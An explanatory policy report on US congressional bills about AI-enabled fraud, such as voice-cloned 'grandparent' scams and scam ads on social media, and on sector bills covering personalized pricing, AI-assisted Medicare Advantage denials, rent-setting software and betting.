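Scammers use AI to copy voices, invent faces and hold thousands of conversations at once. Members of Congress have responded with five bipartisan bills. Four would mainly target scammers, by raising penalties, banning impersonation or requiring disclosure that a call uses AI. The fifth, the SCAM Act, would make social media companies check who buys ads on their platforms. Fraud is already a serious crime, so each bill's value depends on whether it would prevent scams that existing law fails to stop.

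### A call from a grandson in trouble

Suppose scammers use AI to copy the voice of a retired woman's grandson and then call her. The voice, crying, says that he has injured someone in a car accident and needs bail money, and begs her not to tell his parents. A man claiming to be a lawyer then asks for $9,000 by wire transfer. She goes to her bank and sends it. That evening she learns that her grandson was at work all day and that the voice was fake.

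A few weeks later she sees an advertisement on a social network for a firm that offers to recover stolen money for a fee, but this firm is also a fraud. Such "recovery scams" are common enough that the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts them separately. It lists more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 from people who had dealt in cryptocurrency.

The law could act at five points in this story, but the bills concentrate on the first.

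| Who could prevent the loss | How | Bills that act there |
|---|---|---|
| The caller | By not making the call, for fear of punishment | AI Fraud Deterrence Act, AI Fraud Accountability Act, Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, QUIET Act |
| The company that offers the voice tool | By checking that the grandson agreed to the copy | Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, in limited cases |
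| The phone company | By blocking the call or warning about it | None clearly |
| The social network | By checking the advertiser before running the advertisement | SCAM Act |
| The bank | By questioning or delaying an unusual transfer | None |

### How much of the loss involves AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI. About 22,000 of the million complaints contained AI-related information, and these accounted for $893 million, or roughly 4% of the losses. People aged 60 and over filed about one in seven of the AI-related complaints but suffered nearly 40% of the $893 million in losses.

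The FTC separately collects reports of all kinds of fraud. Reported losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026). Imposter scams accounted for $3.5 billion of the 2025 total, the FTC (2026) reported, but it did not estimate how much of that involved AI. Adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice, because some victims report to both.

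Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or about 70%, of the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI. The scammers use AI to write messages to many victims at once or to produce videos in which celebrities seem to endorse an investment. The best-known AI scam, the call from a fake grandson, accounted for just over $5 million.

The 4% share is probably too low, because victims who never suspect AI will not mention it. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, which cost Americans more than $8 billion in total. But a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the scam would have failed without it, since scammers were calling grandparents and inventing investment opportunities long before they could clone a voice.

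Estimates that allow for unreported fraud are much higher. The Consumer Federation of America put the 2025 cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion and of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate builds on the FBI's numbers, and both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so they are not independent evidence of AI's share.

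### What the law already forbids

Callers who pose as a grandson and a lawyer to trick someone out of money commit wire fraud, a federal crime that covers schemes to take money by deception over phone lines or the internet. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. The same law and penalties apply whether the callers used AI or imitated a voice themselves.

The FTC's impersonation rule, finalized in 2024, lets the agency seek refunds and fines in court from anyone who poses as a business or government agency. By mid-2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. Many of the defendants the FTC names were businesses selling products such as health insurance or debt relief. The rule might cover a scammer who poses as a lawyer if he claims to work for a real firm, but it does not cover one who poses as a victim's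 grandson. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but in its 2026 account it still describes the rule as covering the impersonation of agencies and businesses.

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using one. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to three times that if the violation was deliberate.

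That ruling is now less secure because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law when people sue under it. Judges may well agree that a cloned voice is artificial, since that is the ordinary meaning of the word, but Congress could settle the question by writing the FCC's reading into the statute.

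### Heavier sentences and new bans on impersonation

The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), H.R. 6306, would set separate penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence." The maximum fine for wire fraud would be $1 million. The bill's maximum prison terms of 20 and 30 years match existing law, and the three-year maximum for impersonating a federal official would also stay the same. However, *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the bill as raising maximum prison terms.

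The bill might help some defendants. It would add a 20-year maximum for AI-assisted wire fraud after the provision that allows 30 years in prison when a fraud affects a bank. Someone who used AI to defraud a bank's customers could argue that the lower maximum applies. The bill also does not specify how much AI assistance counts, so a scammer who used a chatbot only to correct spelling might face the AI penalty.

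The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, S. 3982, would make it a crime to pose as someone else through a realistic fake image or recording with intent to defraud. The crime would include posing as an invented person, so it could reach a romance scammer who uses an AI-generated face. The maximum sentence would be three years. A prosecutor who could prove intent to defraud could usually charge wire fraud instead, which carries a maximum of 20 years.

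The bill's civil half would add more by letting the FTC seek fines for a first violation, including from someone who copies a relative's voice. This would fill the gap in the impersonation rule. The FTC would have to prove intent to defraud, which it does not need to prove in an ordinary deception case.

The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025), S. 3495, would also ban copying anyone's image or voice with intent to defraud. It would write the FTC's existing ban on impersonating businesses and agencies into statute, so a later FTC could not repeal it. It would also cover people who give a scammer "substantial assistance" when they know, or should reasonably know, what the scammer is doing.

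That provision could apply to a company whose software copied the grandson's voice, but only if the company had reason to know that this particular customer was committing fraud. Knowing only that some customers commit fraud would probably not be enough. A company that ignored complaints about an account could be liable, but the bill would not require companies to check whether people had agreed to have their voices copied, and one that never checked might not be liable.

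Both bans also leave out much of what AI does in investment scams. They apply to images and voices, so they would not cover a chatbot that spends weeks persuading someone by text to buy worthless cryptocurrency, unless the scammer also used a fake picture, recording or video.

### Whether penalties deter offenders abroad

Sponsors of these bills argue that clearer laws and higher penalties will discourage scammers. Congressman Vern Buchanan's office promises in *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear That If You Use AI* that anyone who commits this kind of fraud will be prosecuted. Congress cannot guarantee that alone, because many offenders are abroad. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators in April that "we cannot overstate how big an overseas problem this is for us," according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026).

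Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Someone in a foreign scam center who sees little chance of arrest has little reason to care whether the fine is $250,000 or $1 million. Longer sentences also will not deter the many workers who are forced to send scam messages. According to the FBI, organized criminals based largely in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and use victims of human trafficking as forced labor.

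The Accountability Act would apply to offenders abroad and direct the FTC to list, within 90 days, the ten countries where the most violations originate. The FTC could then negotiate agreements with those countries, and the Justice Department would review its own arrangements with their police. These steps could increase the chance of arrest, which matters most for deterrence, but they depend on governments that may be unwilling or unable to act against scam centers.

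The case for higher penalties is stronger for offenders in the United States, such as people who collect cash from victims or launder the proceeds. Higher penalties might also help prosecutors persuade these offenders to cooperate against the organizers. But they already face up to 20 years in prison.

Warning victims before they pay may do more than penalties, and it does not require arresting scammers in other countries. The FBI estimates that its Operation Level Up, in which agents identify and warn people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

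### Making callers disclose AI

The *Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act* (2025), or QUIET Act, would require a notice at the start of any robocall or automated text that uses AI to imitate a human. A call made with an artificial voice counts as a robocall even if a person dialed the number, so the rule would probably cover a scammer who uses an AI voice to pose as someone's grandson. The bill would also double the maximum fines under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 when a caller uses AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm.

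The Scam Prevention Act contains a similar disclosure rule, which would apply to anyone who "makes or transmits" a call. A court might read "transmits" to include phone companies. They would object that they cannot know what is said on every call, and the sponsors may not have intended to make them responsible for it.

A scammer who fakes a grandson's voice is already willing to commit wire fraud and will not obey a rule that requires callers to disclose AI. Legitimate businesses will comply, such as an airline whose AI agent calls to rebook a flight. Their customers may value the notice, but those calls were not defrauding anyone. As with labels on videos, the notices could also make scam calls more convincing, because people may assume that a call without a notice is real.

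A better argument for the rule is that violations would be easier to prove, because the FCC would need to show only that a call used AI to imitate a person without disclosing it, and not what the caller intended. But the 2024 ruling already makes most such calls illegal unless the recipient agreed to them, so the advantage would be small where courts follow that ruling.

Fines also work only if someone pays them. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and Kramer said in 2025 that he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had carried the calls, could not ignore the regulator without putting its business at risk, and it agreed to pay $1 million.

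Phone companies already have to use a system that helps verify whether a call comes from the number shown on the screen. The system cannot detect a fake voice, and none of the five bills would clearly require phone companies to do more.

### Duties on platforms that sell advertisements

The *SCAM Act* (2026) applies the same reasoning to social media companies, which earn money from scammers' ads and are easier to find than the scammers themselves. A platform would break the law if it accepted payment for a fraudulent or deceptive ad without taking reasonable steps to keep it off the site.

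The SCAM Act would require a platform to verify an advertiser's legal name, location and government ID, or a company's registration documents, before running an advertisement. The platform would also need systems to detect fraud and impersonation, and a tool for users to report suspicious advertisements. After a report, it would have 72 hours to investigate and another 24 to remove the advertisement if it found a violation of the law. A scam could stay up for four days after someone reported it, twice the limit that the TAKE IT DOWN Act sets for intimate images. Unlike that law, the SCAM Act would require checks before anyone complains.

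The FTC could seek fines for a first violation, and states could seek compensation for their residents. Victims could sue for their losses, and courts could triple the award if the platform acted knowingly. The bill would remove the main protection that Section 230 gives platforms against such claims, but keep the protection for removing material in good faith. A platform could ask the FTC to approve its fraud program in advance. If the platform then followed the program and gave it adequate resources, courts would presume the platform had taken reasonable steps.

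The bill might have protected the woman in the example from the recovery firm, because requiring a valid ID would make some fraudsters give up and others easier to trace. Some would still use stolen documents or take over an honest advertiser's account. The bill requires measures against false identities, but no check will catch all of them.

Supporters argue that platforms have too little reason to act on their own. Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal Meta documents linked about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to advertisements for scams and other illicit products, as Affroom recounts. Meta replied that the figure in the documents was an overestimate, according to LexisNexis' *US Senators unveil bill to prevent scam ads on social media platforms*. Even with a much smaller share, Meta would still earn a great deal from advertisements it ought to reject. Senator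 Ruben Gallego, the bill's lead sponsor, argues in a statement published by the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno that a company that profits from advertisements is responsible for making sure they are not fraudulent.

The platform is well placed to stop a fraudulent advertisement because it sees the advertisement and takes the payment before any victim is involved. But the bill would miss many other scams:

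- It covers only sites that mainly host what users post, so it would probably not cover advertisements on a search engine.
- It covers only paid advertisements, so a scammer could still use a free post, a fake profile or a private message.
- It would do nothing about the phone call that cost the woman $9,000.

Advertisements are only one of the ways scammers reach victims. The FBI reports that cryptocurrency investment scams often begin with a text message or on a dating app and then move quickly to a messaging service.

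Nearly every scam ends with a payment, so the bank often has the last chance to prevent the loss. Under existing U.S. law, a bank must usually refund an electronic transfer that a thief makes from a customer's account, but not one that the customer is tricked into making. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money by domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The rule gives banks a strong reason to question unusual payments, but it also costs them money and may delay legitimate ones.

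None of the five bills would change who bears the loss. The SCAM Act would only order the FTC to report within nine months on gaps in the rules, including those on payment fraud. The Ohio Bankers League supports the bill because it would "bring social media companies into the fight," said its president, Michael Adelman. Banks have an interest in making someone else responsible, but the argument is sound, though limited. Consumer Reports, which has no such interest, also supports the bill.

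### Support from both parties and no votes

On August 3, 2026, Steptoe listed all five bills as introduced, with no further progress.

| Bill | Main sponsors | First introduced in this Congress |
|---|---|---|
| QUIET Act (H.R. 1027 / S. 3354) | House: Sorensen (D), Ciscomani (R); Senate: Curtis (R), Blumenthal (D) | February 5, 2025 |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act (H.R. 6306) | House: Lieu (D), Dunn (R) | November 25, 2025 |
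| Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495) | Senate: Klobuchar (D), Capito (R) | December 16, 2025 |
| SCAM Act (H.R. 7548 / S. 3774) | House: Meuser (R); Senate: Gallego (D), Moreno (R) | February 4, 2026, in the Senate |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (H.R. 7786 / S. 3982) | House: Buchanan (R), Soto (D); Senate: Sheehy (R), Blunt Rochester (D) | March 4, 2026, in the Senate |

Steptoe's list can omit committee action. In August, it still showed the NO FAKES Act as introduced, although the Senate Judiciary Committee had advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

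The scam bills have faced little open opposition, so they have probably been delayed because no one who controls the agenda has made them a priority. Three of them went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which spent its August 5 markup on children's online safety. On September 16 the committee voted 18 to 10 to approve a bill to limit government pressure on broadcasters and online platforms, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Floor time is also short, and leaders have little reason to use it on a bill that mostly repeats existing criminal law.

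The bills also compete because their provisions overlap. The Accountability Act and the Scam Prevention Act would both ban voice copying with intent to defraud, and the Scam Prevention Act and the QUIET Act would both require AI callers to identify themselves. Each bill has different Senate sponsors. The sponsors could combine the bills without much difficulty, since the overlapping provisions don't conflict in principle, but at least one senator would have to give up being lead sponsor.

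Responsibility is just as divided among federal agencies. At least 13 of them work against scams, largely independently of one another, according to *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony from Congress's auditor, GAO. GAO called for a government-wide strategy, without which no single agency is responsible for telling Congress which of these bills would help most.

The SCAM Act faces a different problem because it would cost large companies money and expose them to lawsuits. Section 230 has divided Congress for years, and platforms don't need to oppose the bill publicly if it never reaches a markup. Of the five bills, only this one would put substantial new duties on companies that can prevent some of the losses, so it is the most useful and probably the hardest to pass.

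Representative Eric Sorensen introduced an earlier version of the QUIET Act in January 2024, and an earlier version of the AI Fraud Deterrence Act followed that November, according to *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

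## Rules for pricing, health insurance and other sectors

The scam bills would apply to anyone who uses AI to deceive. Other bills would regulate one use of AI in one market, usually through the agency that already oversees that market. For example, Medicare's regulator would check how insurers use software to refuse care, and the FTC would police stores that use personal data to set prices.

Sector-specific bills can set precise duties. A health insurance bill can specify who must approve a denial, while a law covering every important use of AI has to describe duties in general terms. The regulator also starts with relevant knowledge. For example, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, already collects insurers' figures on denials and appeals.

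Sector-specific bills protect people unevenly. The same bill could give a 66-year-old with a private Medicare plan a right to a doctor's review but give nothing to her 60-year-old husband, who is insured through his job. Each sector also needs its own bill and supporters, which favors people with well-organized advocates. Bills that would require companies to assess AI across many sectors are meant to avoid these gaps.

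### How personal data can set a price

Suppose a store pays $60 for each child's car seat, and three parents are willing to pay at most $130, $100 and $80 for one. If the store has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $100, which sells two seats for a total profit of $80.

Suppose software estimates each parent's limit from personal data. The first parent wants delivery today and has not looked anywhere else. The third has compared prices on four websites and left a seat in her cart overnight. The store charges each parent their limit, sells three seats and makes $130. The first parent pays $30 more than before, the second pays the same, and the third buys a seat she would otherwise have gone without.

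Critics of personalized pricing worry mainly about customers like the first parent, while retailers point to customers like the third. No federal law generally forbids stores from charging two shoppers different prices for the same product.

### What the pricing bill would ban

The *Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act* (2025), H.R. 4640, would ban most pricing of this kind. Democratic Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced it in July 2025. Delta Air Lines had just told investors that it was expanding its test of an AI pricing tool, according to PYMNTS's *Bill Introduced to Ban Use of AI For ‘Surveillance-Based Pricing and Wages’* (2025).

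The bill would ban "surveillance-based price setting," in which a company uses an automated decision system to "offer or inform" a customized price for a person or group, based even partly on surveillance data (congress.wiki, 2025). Because the definition includes "inform," a manager who sets the final price after seeing the software's estimate would still break the law. The bill would also ban similar methods of setting wages.

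The *Lower Grocery Prices Act* (2026), H.R. 8229, from New Hampshire Democrat Chris Pappas, uses the same definition of surveillance-based pricing but would apply the ban only to food and agricultural goods. It defines surveillance data as information about a person's traits or behavior that a company gets by observation or inference, including data it buys from others.

Neither definition covers a price that changes for everyone at once, such as a higher fare for all passengers on a holiday weekend. A store could also show different prices to randomly chosen shoppers, because it would not be using data about them.

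Casar's bill would still allow public discounts for broad groups, such as students or veterans, and loyalty programs that customers choose to join, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary (2025). Companies would have to state the rules clearly, offer the deal to everyone who qualifies, and use any personal data only to run the discount. Pappas's bill would also allow price differences that reflect the reasonable cost of serving different customers, which might include delivery to a remote address.

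The store in the example could therefore take $20 off for every member of its loyalty program, but it could not send the same coupon only to the third parent based on its software's prediction that she would leave without it. If the ban did not cover personal discounts, a store could evade it by raising its list price to $130 and calling every lower price a discount.

The disclosure rule is harder to justify. Companies would have to publish their procedures 180 days before using automated systems for the permitted discounts. They would also have to explain what data they use and how it affects prices, and let customers correct mistakes. The explanations and corrections are useful, but the wait could discourage a store from offering even a simple discount for teachers.

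The FTC and the states would enforce Casar's bill, and injured customers could sue. Pappas's bill also allows all three to act, and it would award customers $3,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. Courts could triple that amount for willful violations. A shopper overcharged by $2 would therefore have a reason to sue, but a chain that wrongly customized prices for a million shoppers could in theory owe $3 billion. Retailers will probably resist these damages more than any other part of the bill.

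Another difficulty with relying on the FTC is that it has no authority over airlines, the industry that prompted Casar's bill. Pappas's bill would extend the FTC's authority to telephone companies and nonprofits for this purpose, but does not mention airlines.

### How common personalized pricing is

Companies can buy tools that tailor prices to individual shoppers, but public evidence is less clear about how often they use them. In January 2025 the FTC published early findings from the records of firms that sell pricing tools and advice. Those firms had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing stores. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The FTC did not measure how many shoppers had paid a different price as a result.

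In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative published a study of prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. In it, 437 volunteers checked the prices of the same products at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that the differences came from random price tests that did not use personal data, and it soon ended the tests. If Instacart's account is correct, the best-known example of unequal online prices would have been legal under either bill.

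Delta also told senators in August 2025 that it did not use personal data to set individual fares and had no plans to do so. Outsiders cannot easily check such statements, because a passenger sees only one fare and does not know why it changed.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in 2025 over a New York law that requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The federation argued that stores use such data to offer discounts and promotions, and that the required notice would mislead customers. A federal judge dismissed the suit that October.

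Shoppers as a group can lose even though retailers are right that some pay less, as the third parent did. The first parent lost $30, and the third paid exactly what the seat was worth to her, so the store took the whole gain from that sale. Competition would limit this if the first parent looked elsewhere, but the software charged her more because she was unlikely to.

One possible compromise is to follow New York's approach and require disclosure without restricting prices. This would preserve personal discounts, but a notice may not help customers much if they cannot see what others paid.

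### How software enters a decision about care

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. It matters most in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, which covers more than 35 million people. Nearly all of them need approval for some services, particularly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

Software can check whether a request is complete, compare it with the insurer's criteria and approve routine cases immediately. It can also predict how much care a patient will need or flag requests for closer review.

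Suppose a 78-year-old woman breaks her hip, and her doctor requests 21 days in a nursing facility. The insurer's software compares her with earlier patients and predicts she will need 14. The insurer approves 14 days, which counts as a partial denial. The prediction may be accurate for the average patient but wrong for her, perhaps because she lives alone on the third floor.

Federal rules already require a physician or another suitable health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical necessity. CMS has also told these insurers that they may not deny care using an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. The question for Congress is therefore how to ensure that the professional genuinely reviews each denial.

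ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 claim denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged the claims. Cigna responded that the system was a simple tool for paying routine claims faster and reviewed only treatment that patients had already received.

### The Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act

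The *Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act* (2026), H.R. 9734, would tighten the review of Medicare Advantage denials. Its sponsors, New Jersey Democrat Herb Conaway and North Carolina Republican Greg Murphy, are both doctors.

A qualified physician, supervised by the plan's medical director, would have to review and approve any denial made with the help of AI. The physician would have to attest that the denial rests on their own medical judgment and that AI neither generated nor dictated it. *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (2026), an announcement from Conaway's office, adds that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could audit insurers' use of AI. Auditors could examine algorithms, internal policies, employee practices and the share of denials that insurers later reverse.

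Patients would learn that AI had contributed to the decision and which physician had reviewed it, according to an automated summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA. Their own doctor could speak to the reviewer. Insurers would have to keep records for ten years and report to HHS every 90 days.

In the hip example, the reviewer would have to consider the woman's living conditions before cutting her stay to 14 days. But the attestation leaves some doubt about whether AI generated the denial. If the reviewer reads her file and agrees with the software's number, AI probably did not generate it, but a reviewer who agreed after two seconds could sign the same form. The audits are therefore the most important part of the bill, because they could reveal a reviewer who signs hundreds of denials an hour or an insurer that loses most of its appeals.

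The bill would apply from the 2027 plan year, according to LeadingAge's *New Bill Aims to Rein in AI-Driven MA Prior Authorization Denials*. That year starts in January, so Congress would have to change the date even if it passed the bill soon.

### The Doctors Not AI Act

The Doctors Not AI Act, introduced on September 1, 2026, would protect people with employer health plans or insurance they buy themselves, whom Conaway's bill leaves out. Its sponsors are Republicans Tom Barrett of Michigan and Buddy Carter of Georgia and Democrats Greg Landsman of Ohio and Kim Schrier of Washington, according to *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026), from Barrett's office. FastDemocracy's *HR 10210* (2026) lists a bill with the same introduction date and subject.

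Insurers could still use AI to help process claims. But only a licensed health professional with appropriate expertise could decide that care was not medically necessary, after independently reviewing the patient's circumstances, according to *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions*. Insurers would also have to disclose their use of AI and give patients the AI-generated information behind a decision, according to *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026), a post by Barrett's office. If software had predicted too short a stay for the woman's husband, this information would let his doctor respond to the prediction directly.

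Both bills restrict denials but let software approve care on its own. The distinction is sensible, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. Several states have adopted it. From January 2027, Georgia's SB 544 will bar health insurers from issuing AI denials that a licensed provider has not reviewed, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But federal law keeps states from regulating most aspects of Medicare Advantage or the plans that large employers fund themselves, so patients in those plans depend on Congress for similar protection. Neither federal bill covers Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes.

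### What the figures on denials show

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

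The reversal rate does not show that four in five denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some requests succeed the second time only because the doctor has added missing paperwork. About 380,000 denials were reversed, roughly 9% of the total. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have been upheld on appeal.

The figures also do not show AI's effect on denials, because insurers do not have to report which decisions involved it. The denial rate rose from 6.4% in 2023 but had been nearly as high in 2022, at 7.4%. In 2024, it ranged from 4.2% at Elevance to 12.8% at UnitedHealth. Differences in which services need approval may explain some of that gap.

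In an American Medical Association survey, 61% of doctors said they feared that insurers' use of unregulated AI was increasing prior authorization denials, according to the association's *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (2025). The survey is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because it measures doctors' fears and the association has long campaigned against prior authorization.

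Insurers reply that technology speeds up approvals. CVS Health, which owns Aetna, says it approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. The same article puts the company's Medicare Advantage denial rate above 10%, so the two figures evidently cover different requests. In June 2025, all the major Medicare Advantage insurers pledged to make prior authorization easier, partly through technology, Fierce Healthcare reported. The Regulatory Relief Coalition, a group of physician organizations, says doctors and patients have seen little change since.

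Better data would settle more of this argument than further surveys. The bill that has advanced furthest might supply it.

### A prior authorization bill passes the House

On December 2, 2026, the House passed the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, H.R. 3514, by voice vote. The bill would require Medicare Advantage insurers to handle approval requests through a standard electronic system and publish more about their decisions. It would also clarify HHS's power to set deadlines for answering those requests, according to *House passes Riley-backed bill to speed up Medicare Advantage approvals* (2026), a local news report.

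The *Improving Seniors’ Timely Access to Care Act of 2025* (2025) is mainly about delays in care, but the Senate version has provisions on AI. As introduced, that version would require each insurer to report how many requests it approved and denied using AI or similar technology, and to describe that technology. CMS would publish the figures for each plan. Researchers could compare AI's share of denials with the reversal rate, but the figures would not separate software that only sorted the files from software that recommended the outcome. The House amended its version before passing it.

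The bill might also increase the use of AI. It would direct federal agencies to study instant decisions for services that insurers routinely approve, and such decisions would almost certainly depend on software. Under the Senate text, they would examine how fully automated decisions affect patients in rural and low-income areas.

Support for limits on insurers has not extended to Medicare's own use of AI. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR, which uses AI to help review requests for certain services under traditional Medicare in six states. The companies running the reviews receive a share of Medicare's savings, which gives them a reason to deny requests. The Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, H.R. 6361, would stop the pilot, and the House Appropriations Committee took a step toward blocking it in June (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI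 prior authorization pilot*).

On July 16, however, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot, according to Medical Economics' *Doctors cheer payment bill as Senate keeps AI prior auths in Medicare* (2026). Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026) describes it as a party-line vote. Republicans were willing to restrict private insurers' software, but most would not vote against their own administration's program.

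### Rent, credit, betting and electricity

Rent-setting software raises a different problem from personalized pricing because it uses competitors' data instead of the customer's. Landlords in the same city send data on their rents and vacancies to one company, whose software recommends a rent to each of them. Rents may then rise as if the landlords had agreed on them, even without any direct contact between them.

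The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (S. 232), which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2025, would make it easier to prove in court that competitors illegally agreed on prices. It would ban, in any industry, pricing software that uses competitors' confidential data. Courts would presume an illegal agreement in some cases where competitors shared such data through software. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a separate ban for rental housing.

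RealPage, the best-known supplier of rent-pricing software, argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. The Justice Department sued it under existing antitrust law in 2024, and in November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that limits its use of confidential data. The case weakens the argument that Congress must act, but the settlement binds only RealPage.

Lenders must already explain credit rejections and avoid discrimination when they use AI. A prominent bipartisan bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, introduced in July 2025, would loosen the rules by letting banks and other financial firms test AI products under an alternative plan for meeting some regulations. Supporters say uncertainty about old rules keeps firms from trying useful products. The risk is that the tests would involve real borrowers, whose protection would depend on how carefully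 regulators examined each plan.

The SAFE Bet Act, H.R. 2087 and S. 1033, would bar sports betting companies from using AI to track a customer's wagers, aim offers at particular people or create products such as microbets, which are wagers on a single moment like the next pitch. Its Democratic sponsors, Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal, want to stop companies from finding and encouraging people who are likely to lose heavily. The American Gaming Association, which represents the industry, argues that states already regulate betting and that strict federal rules would drive customers to illegal sites. The usual case for a sector bill is weaker here because no federal agency has long experience of this market. On August 3, Steptoe listed the bill as only introduced.

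AI can raise household electricity bills, even for people who never use it. Data centers need so much power that utilities may have to build new plants and lines, and households can end up sharing the cost. The dispute is over how much of that cost the data centers should pay. Congress has limited direct control over household rates because state commissions set most of them.

In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on these costs as the only AI legislation that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections, but called it "relatively toothless." A far stricter bill from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that, among other things, kept later centers from raising consumers' energy costs. Steptoe listed that bill,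 too, as only introduced.

### Why health insurance moved first

| Bill | Parties of main sponsors | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act (H.R. 3514) | Both | Passed House, December 2, 2026 |
| Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act (H.R. 9734) | Both | Introduced July 16, 2026 |
| Doctors Not AI Act (H.R. 10210) | Both | Introduced September 1, 2026 |
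| Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act (H.R. 4640) | Democratic | Introduced July 23, 2025 |
| Lower Grocery Prices Act (H.R. 8229) | Democratic | Introduced April 9, 2026 |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (S. 232) | Democratic | Introduced January 2025 |
| SAFE Bet Act (H.R. 2087 / S. 1033) | Democratic | Introduced |

The health bills have sponsors from both parties, while the bills on pricing, rent and betting come from Democrats. One reason may be that the health bills regulate a program the federal government already funds or a product it already oversees closely. A ban on personalized prices would apply to ordinary stores, whose prices Congress has mostly not regulated.

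Industry's position also matters. H.R. 3514 has more than 300 endorsements, including some from insurers, according to the Regulatory Relief Coalition. The bill would make insurers publish awkward figures, but they would still make the coverage decisions. The Congressional Budget Office also found that an earlier version would not affect federal spending, which removed another common objection. By contrast, the bills covering retailers and betting companies would take away one of their ways of making money. Shoppers also have no lobby comparable to the American Medical Association.

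The choice of committee also affected the bills. H.R. 3514 went to two House committees, Ways and Means and Energy and Commerce. By June it had enough cosponsors to qualify for a faster route to the floor, according to Roll Call's *Prior authorization bill now eligible for House fast track* (2026). Ways and Means approved it 42–0 on July 15. Energy and Commerce then added it to another bill, which the committee passed by a wide margin, according to *Prior authorization reform is on the march*, by American Medical Association president Willie Underwood. H.R. 3514 had 313 cosponsors by the end of November, according to LegiList's page on the bill.

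Casar's pricing bill went to three committees, including Education and Workforce because of its rules on wages. BillTrack50 showed no action on it in the nine months after its introduction. Pappas's bill leaves out wages and so avoids that committee, but it would protect shoppers only when they buy food. The Doctors Not AI Act also has to go through three committees, because it covers employer health plans.

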